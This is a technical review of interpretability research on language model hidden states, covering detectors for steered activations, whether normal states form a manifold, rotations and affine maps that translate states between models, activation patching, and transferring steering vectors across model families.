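Learned models of normal states make fewer assumptions about the shape of the region those states occupy. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on a billion hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama language model. To repair a steered state, they mixed it with an equal share of noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps, which moved the state towards the normal region. After this repair, the language model wrote more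 fluently at the same strength of steering effect. This is good evidence that part of the damage from steering comes from abnormal states, not only from the change in content.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on ESM-2's states, its probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.82 with their simple score across 4,400 sequences from many steering settings. Within single settings, the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.90 and was lowest for the most collapsed states. The two detectors therefore flag the same settings as abnormal, but often flag different sequences within a setting.

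Reconstruction error is another common signal. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, and a large error suggests that the state contains something the features don't cover. But autoencoders also lose part of ordinary states. Luo and colleagues replaced the states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and the model's prediction loss rose by 0.198. With their diffusion model's reconstructions, it rose by 0.051. They suspect that the autoencoder's outputs are further off the manifold because it gives up some accuracy to use few features.

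A language model can also learn to report interference with its own states. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering vectors. The best detection rate was 95.5% for concepts absent from training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Detection of new types of steering vector correlated strongly (above 0.9) with their cosine similarity to the direction used in training, so the models had apparently learned to recognize particular directions rather than abnormal states in general. They also became easier to steer in one test, so detecting the intervention didn't protect them from it.

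### Whether ordinary states form a manifold

These detectors measure how unusual a vector is, without requiring ordinary vectors to lie on a manifold. *Why Steering Works* assumes that a manifold exists but does not specify its geometry. A 2025 paper is titled *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*. That claim may not hold for embeddings of whole texts or hidden states in later layers, but it is a reason to test the assumption.

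*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes hidden states as lying in separate regions, or basins. In a map of the states around English, Chinese and Greek text, each language had its own basin, and English, the model's main training language, had the largest. The paper proposes choosing the steering strength separately for each state so that the steered state lands inside a basin. If this description is right, a state halfway between two basins could be abnormal but close to the overall mean, so a single Mahalanobis distance would rate it as typical.

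"Atypical" is a weaker claim than "off-manifold" and fits the evidence better. It also makes clear that the answer depends on which reference texts are used. States from random amino acid strings are atypical compared with those from natural proteins, but ESM-2 does produce them when it reads such strings.

### A direct test

None of the experiments on vec2vec, the pathology encoders, Pythia or ESM-2 compares how often a language model's steered and unsteered states fail to translate. The evidence against treating a failed translation as a sign that a vector is off-manifold comes from ordinary vectors that also fail. It is still unclear how reliably off-manifold vectors fail, and the 90% in the base-rate example is an assumption.

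A direct test could start with a translator that works well on new texts of several kinds, including technical ones. The researcher would translate unedited states, states steered at increasing strengths, and states swapped for those of other ordinary texts. The swapped states are a necessary control because their content changes but they stay within the normal range. If their translations fail as often as those of steered states, failure is a sign that a state was edited rather than that it is abnormal.

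Adversarial prompts are optimized to make a model misbehave, but they are still text, so running the target model on the same prompt gives a correct translation for comparison. A translation could fail either because the source model's hidden state is abnormal or because the translator wasn't trained on such unusual text. Retraining the translator with some adversarial prompts included would help separate these two causes.

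The researcher should also run a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector on the same states, with the translator and the detector set to the same false-alarm rate. A translator is harder to build than either detector and needs a second model, so it would be worth building only if it caught abnormal states that the detectors miss, such as those that collapse towards the mean.

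## Whether translated states work inside another language model

Most of the high translation scores so far come from text embeddings. A search engine only compares embeddings, so a translated one only needs to be closer to the correct embedding than to any other. A translated hidden state has to work as input to the receiving model's later layers, whose output may depend on directions that contribute very little to the state's length.

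Suppose the receiving model's own state for a prompt is (10, 0.5), and its later layers produce "Paris" when the second coordinate is positive and "Berlin" when it is negative. A translated state of (10, −0.5) has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the model's own state but produces "Berlin", while (5, 5) has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 but produces the correct answer, "Paris".

Training also gives less reason to expect shared distances among hidden states. Contrastive training rewards an embedding model for the similarities among its vectors, whereas next-token prediction rewards only the final output, which can be the same in two models even if the distances among their hidden states differ. Distances can differ at earlier layers too. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that later layers can undo the effect of multiplying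 a layer's hidden states by any invertible matrix.

Activation patching directly tests what hidden states do in a model. A researcher replaces hidden states in one run of a model with states from another run and observes how the output changes. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) does this with words in different languages inside one multilingual model, so it needs no translator. States from a different model must be translated first. If the output then changes correctly, the receiving model can evidently use the translated states. This is better evidence than similarity between the translated states and the receiving model's own, provided that the translator was not trained to produce that output. A translator trained on the task can succeed by producing states the receiving model would not normally produce.

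### Language models that never shared a language

Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on models each trained on a single language. Most of their experiments use the Goldfish models for nine languages, including English, French, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. These models have the same architecture and 125 million parameters each, but different vocabularies and training texts. In samples of the training texts for the other eight languages, at most 0.1% of lines were in English, so the models can hardly have learned to match the languages from English text in their training data.

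They first gave the models translations of the same sentences and summarized each sentence by a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states, in which later tokens count more. At the last layer, linear CKA between two models averaged 0.78 over the 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 after shuffling the sentences of one language. With 0.17 as the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' calibration formula, about 0.73 remains, so width alone doesn't explain the agreement. (The paper's tables are not fully consistent. For plain averages of the tokens, its summary gives 0.72 and 0.15, while its full list of language pairs averages 0.79 and 0.23. The gap is about the same.)

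Agreement was much weaker for single words. When Zhou and colleagues compared the states of words that are translations of each other, CKA was 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling. CKA was higher for languages with similar syntax and rose with the amount of training text, although the models trained on the two smallest datasets were also smaller.

A replication used five models from different research groups, each with roughly 1 billion parameters, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA between them was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. The replication measured only CKA, so all the evidence about rotations and patching comes from the small Goldfish models. These models share a design, which may affect those results. CKA between the English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M, another English model of similar size, was above chance at every layer but lower in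 the middle layers than at either end.

### One rotation for each layer

To find the map between two models, Zhou and colleagues fitted translators on about 4,000 parallel sentences per language pair and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table shows the averages at the last layer, with top-1 accuracy for two pools of candidates:

| Map | Accuracy, test sentences only | Accuracy, training sentences added | Mean squared error |
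|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine map | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

Retrieval worked best in the middle layers. From English to French at layer 8, the rotation picked the right sentence 98.1% of the time, even with the training sentences among the candidates. At the best layers, accuracy was 98.7% for Russian, 97.7% for Chinese and 92.2% for Arabic.

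A flexible map can have a lower squared error than a rotation without recovering more of the text. If the source state contains no information about part of the target, a least-squares map minimizes its error by setting that part to zero. The squared error between two unrelated vectors of length 1 averages 2, but an output of zero has an error of 1. A rotation can't shrink its output, so it can't reduce its error this way.

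This explains the lower error of the flexible maps but not their weaker retrieval. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these maps distort angles, which cosine retrieval depends on. Overfitting may also contribute, because an affine map between 768-dimensional spaces has about 590,000 free parameters, roughly twice as many as a rotation. Refitting all the maps on more sentences would help separate the two explanations.

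### English states in a German model

The patching experiment used 30 countries and their capitals. For example, the English prompt might be "The capital of Japan is" while the German prompt asks for the capital of France. Zhou and colleagues ran the English model and stored its hidden states at the last token of "Japan". They then rotated these states and replaced the German model's states for "Frankreich" with them, from a chosen layer to the last. They had already fitted the rotations to whole sentences, and did not train them on capitals, single words or next-token predictions.

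A trial counted as a success if the German model's probability for Tokyo rose. Over 870 combinations of two countries, rotated English states succeeded in 85% of trials. The German model's own states for the same country, which serve as a ceiling, succeeded in 98%. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English states succeeded in about 50%. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the success rate was 66% to 85% for rotated states and 76% to 98% for the receiving model's own states. Unrotated English states did clearly worse than 50%. The models therefore don't use the same coordinates, which fits the distinction that *A theory of platonic representations in language models* draws between similar neighbourhoods and shared coordinates.

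The 85% comes from the starting layer that worked best for German. With the start fixed at layer 2, the rate was 79.7%. Zhou and colleagues used this fixed start to test other kinds of fact between English and German. The last column shows how far the rotation closed the gap between random vectors and the German model's own states:

| Fact | Trials | Own states | Rotated states | Random vectors | Gap closed |
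|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% | 64% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% | 58% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% | 58% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% | 80% |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% | over 100% |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% | over 100% |

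In the four larger sets, the rotation closed about 60% of the gap. The two smallest sets are too noisy to show that rotated states work better than the model's own. The larger sets also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests, because all 870 capital trials come from 30 countries.

Success is also a weaker result than a changed answer. If the probability of Tokyo rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the model still answers Paris, the trial counts as a success, although Zhou and colleagues describe such results as flipping the prediction. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses stricter measures. It counts a change of answer only if the two possible answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. It also calculates how much of the full change the patch achieves:

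$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \text{LD}_{\text{base}}},$$

where LD is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. If LD is −4 for the original prompt, 4 for the donor prompt and −1 after patching, $R$ is 3/8 and the model still prefers its original answer. The looser measure would normally call this a success.

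Tokyo might also rise only because the patched states no longer indicate France, which could make every other capital more likely. The random vectors make this less plausible, because they raised the donor's capital only about half the time. But random vectors don't resemble the states of any country, so rotated states for a third country, such as Brazil, would be a better control. Tokyo's rank among the 30 capitals would also be a better measure than its rise alone.

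Zhou and colleagues left the affine map out of their main results because it raised the probabilities of both capitals, often raising the original's more. They judged it by whether the donor's capital rose more than the original, a stricter test than the one they used to calculate the rotation's success rates. Their diagnosis that the affine map made the patched states too long, which a rotation cannot do, is still plausible.

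### What the rotation leaves over

If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the source and target states, the rotation leaves a residual $R = XW - Y$. Its effective rank measures how many directions it occupies. With $\sigma_i$ as the singular values of $R$,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The effective rank of the residual equals $d$ if the residual is spread evenly over $d$ directions. At layer 8, for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the effective rank was between 43 and 67 for the target states and between 147 and 246 for the residual. So no correction along a few directions could remove most of the error.

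The residual was also large, at 0.79 to 0.93 times the overall size of the target states. If the rotated and target states have the same overall size, a residual of relative size $r$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - r^2/2$, which is 0.57 to 0.69 here. Dar's rotations between text embeddings reached similar cosines.

Between 88% and 93% of the residual's squared size lay outside the target's ten main directions, and 68% to 73% lay outside its top 50. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the spaces have nearly the same geometry along the main directions, and that the residual matters little because it lies where the target has little variance. But by these figures, the squared size of the mismatch outside the top 50 is roughly 40% to 65% of the whole target's. A mismatch that large would occur if between a fifth and a third of each model's squared size lay outside the top 50 and the two models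 had nothing in common there.

Successful patching shows that the residual doesn't erase which country the prompt named. Picking one country out of 30 takes about 5 bits, which a few directions could carry. The experiment doesn't show that the rest of the state is irrelevant, because it doesn't test how else the German model would have used it. Rotated states worked less well than the model's own, so the imperfect translation hurt performance even on this task. Zhou and colleagues also measured the residual on averages over sentences but patched the states of single words, where the models agree less.

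Patching can also have a success rate well above the baseline even when the state contains a large error. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched states within one Llama model and corrupted their direction by increasing amounts. The success rate fell gradually, from 100% to 82.5%, 67.0%, 33.3% and finally 20.7%.

Mixing states from two models can have effects that neither model shows alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) patched states between the original and fine-tuned versions of the same model. For the Apertus model, the original version scored 0.43 on the paper's measure and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04, but patching some of the fine-tuned version's states into the original lowered its score to −0.48. The patch moved the score in the expected direction, but by nearly twice the difference between the two versions.

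A more direct test of the residual would keep the German model's own state along its 50 main directions and take the rest from the rotated English state. If the model then predicted ordinary German text as well as before, the remaining mismatch would be unimportant.

### Running ordinary text through two models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how well whole texts survive translation. They stitched together a small and a larger model from the same family, trained on the same data, with an affine map that translated the hidden state of every token. They fitted the maps to the receiving model's own states, not to its predictions. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token (lower is better). In the round trip, the receiving model's states go to the other model's space and back:

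| Models | Receiving model alone | Stitched | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| Pythia 160M to 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| GPT-2 medium to small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |
| Gemma-2 9B to 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

Translating states from Gemma-2 2B to 9B raised the loss by 0.92, so the stitched model typically gave the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the 9B model gives it. The stitched model also did worse than the 2B model on its own, so the translation lost information that the smaller model could use. Translating the 2B model's states into the 9B model's space and back raised the loss by only 0.01. However, the two maps were trained partly to undo each other, so this small increase is not evidence that the 9B model can use the translated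 states.

### Moving steering directions

A steering vector is easier to translate than a whole text because the map has to be accurate for only one direction. If $h_B \approx Mh_A + b$, a steering vector $\delta$ in model A becomes $M\delta$ in model B, since the offset $b$ cancels. A probe detects a concept by the dot product $w_A\cdot h_A$, so its counterpart in B has to satisfy $M^\top w_B = w_A$. If $M$ is orthogonal, multiplying by $M$ translates both, but with any other map the same vector can need different translations for steering and probing. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares both uses with maps fitted on neutral text, and notes that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the target model but doesn't show that the two representations are identical.

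Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved steering vectors that make Gemma-2 answer English prompts in another language. These are some of the shares of 163 responses in the intended language:

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
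| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, vectors from the 2B model worked in 22% of the 9B model's responses, compared with 32% for the 9B model's own vectors. Vectors from the 9B model worked in 29% of the 2B model's responses, compared with 54% for the 2B model's own. Results varied sharply by language, and for 12 of the 20, the vectors from the 2B model worked at most 4% of the time. In French, the transferred vector worked far better than the receiving model's own, so a model's own vector does not always set the upper limit.

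Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the web text that Chen, Merullo and colleagues used to train the maps. The failures may therefore come from having too little Czech in the training text, much as vec2vec failed on medical records, rather than from a difference between the models. Retraining the maps on multilingual text would test this. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages, possibly because the training text lacked the special markers that separate turns in a chat.

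The same study moved whole sparse autoencoders between models by translating their feature vectors. The Gemma autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in its original model and 42% after the move to the larger model. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features for particular topics. Some topic features transferred very well and others hardly at all.

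Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain such transfers by proposing that models share a set of universal features. If two models represent the same features with the same strengths, but each projects them linearly into its own space, a linear map can translate the first model's representations into the second's, as long as the first projection preserves all the information that the second does. They fitted affine maps between Gemma-2 2B and 9B and used translated vectors from the 2B model to steer the 9B model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The resulting answer preferences correlated strongly with those produced by the 9B model's own vectors.

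This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Without steering, the 9B model is more likely to give some answers than others, and both steered versions start from these same tendencies. Even a vector with no effect could therefore give a high correlation at low steering strengths. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model would avoid this problem. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to every steering vector, although it should cancel, so all the transferred vectors share a component unrelated to the behaviour.

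Bello and colleagues' evidence for universal features has a similar weakness. They used a linear map to predict the 16,384 feature vectors of a 2B autoencoder from those of a 9B autoencoder, with an error of about 114. If every feature vector has length 1, the matrix of these vectors has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. A linear map from 3,584 unrelated columns would explain about 22% of the squared norm by chance, leaving an error of about 113. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices, but those matrices may simply have had larger entries. The successful steering is better evidence for their hypothesis than this fit.

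### Steering across model families

Models from the same family usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that a steering direction transferred much better from one Llama model to another than from Llama to Qwen. But transfer between families can work. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) moved a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, from Llama to Qwen. It expressed the vector through features found in each model by an autoencoder trained on both.

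Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations can change its output, so these experiments need controls. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with three others of the same length: a random direction, one at right angles to the real one, and one from the wrong layer or source. It treats an effect as specific to a direction only if each control produces less than half of that effect.

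Murphy and Brostow provide the best evidence for a rotation between model families. For each word $t$, they computed the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, at that point or later in the text. This direction is $v_t = J^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the vector that scores the word at the output and $J$ describes the average effect of small changes at the chosen layer on the last layer. They fitted a rotation between the two models' directions for 6,000 words and used it to steer with 300 other words. The rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

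Two models could work identically with different angles among their states, so function alone doesn't explain why a rotation does so well. Training seems to favour similar angles, at least among the directions that promote words. For 23 language models from five families, CKA between these directions averaged 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. The output vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement concerns the vocabulary and not the processing in between. The 92% figure compares two translators with each other, so it doesn't show how close either comes to the receiving model's own direction.

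*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) appears to contradict this result. Over 20 pairings of models, ridge regression between hidden states reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.34, while a rotation scored below zero and below a shuffled control. The paper attributes the rotation's failure to the missing scale factor and offset, and a short calculation supports this. If centred, rotated states are $s$ times as long as their targets and have a cosine of $c$ with them, then

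$$R^2 = 2sc - s^2.$$

With $c = 0.5$, $R^2$ is 0 if the source and target states have equal length and −2 if the source states are twice as long. The best scale factor raises it to 0.25 in either case. A rotation with a negative $R^2$ can therefore still supply a useful steering direction, especially since researchers usually set the length of a steering vector separately.

### From a few directions to the whole space

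Steering experiments test a translator only on the directions they use. Even if a translator maps $k$ steering vectors correctly, it could map vectors orthogonal to them in any way without changing the test results. The 20 language vectors span at most 20 of Gemma-2 9B's 3,584 dimensions. A broader conclusion depends on how researchers chose the directions. Murphy and Brostow's 300 held-out words support a claim about common words in general, but not about grammar, position in the text or other information in a state.

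Even along a tested direction, steering doesn't require an accurate translation. If a transferred vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the right one, doubling its length restores the full component in the right direction. The doubled vector also has a perpendicular component 1.73 times as large, but this may not change the output the researcher measures.

Successfully translating vectors one at a time also doesn't show that the angles between directions agree across models. The transfers within Gemma-2 used affine maps, which can change angles, so they support a linear relation between the models, not a shared metric geometry. Successful transfers by rotation are better evidence for shared angles because rotations preserve angles, but testing one vector at a time still checks the angles only indirectly.

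The side effects of steering could test more directly whether two models share the same angles between word vectors. In Murphy and Brostow's approximation, steering towards word $s$ changes the score of every other word $t$ in proportion to $v_t\cdot v_s$. If the models share these angles, a transferred vector for "elephant" should raise and lower the scores of the same other words as the receiving model's own vector, and by similar relative amounts. This test would compare thousands of relations for each vector instead of a single effect.

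The few directions that transfer between models suggest that models organize some common concepts in similar ways, though not that they share a whole geometry. The loss on ordinary text is evidence against a strong version of that broader claim. An affine map from Gemma-2 2B to 9B could translate the vector for German almost perfectly and still lose much of the information the 9B model needs to predict the next word.
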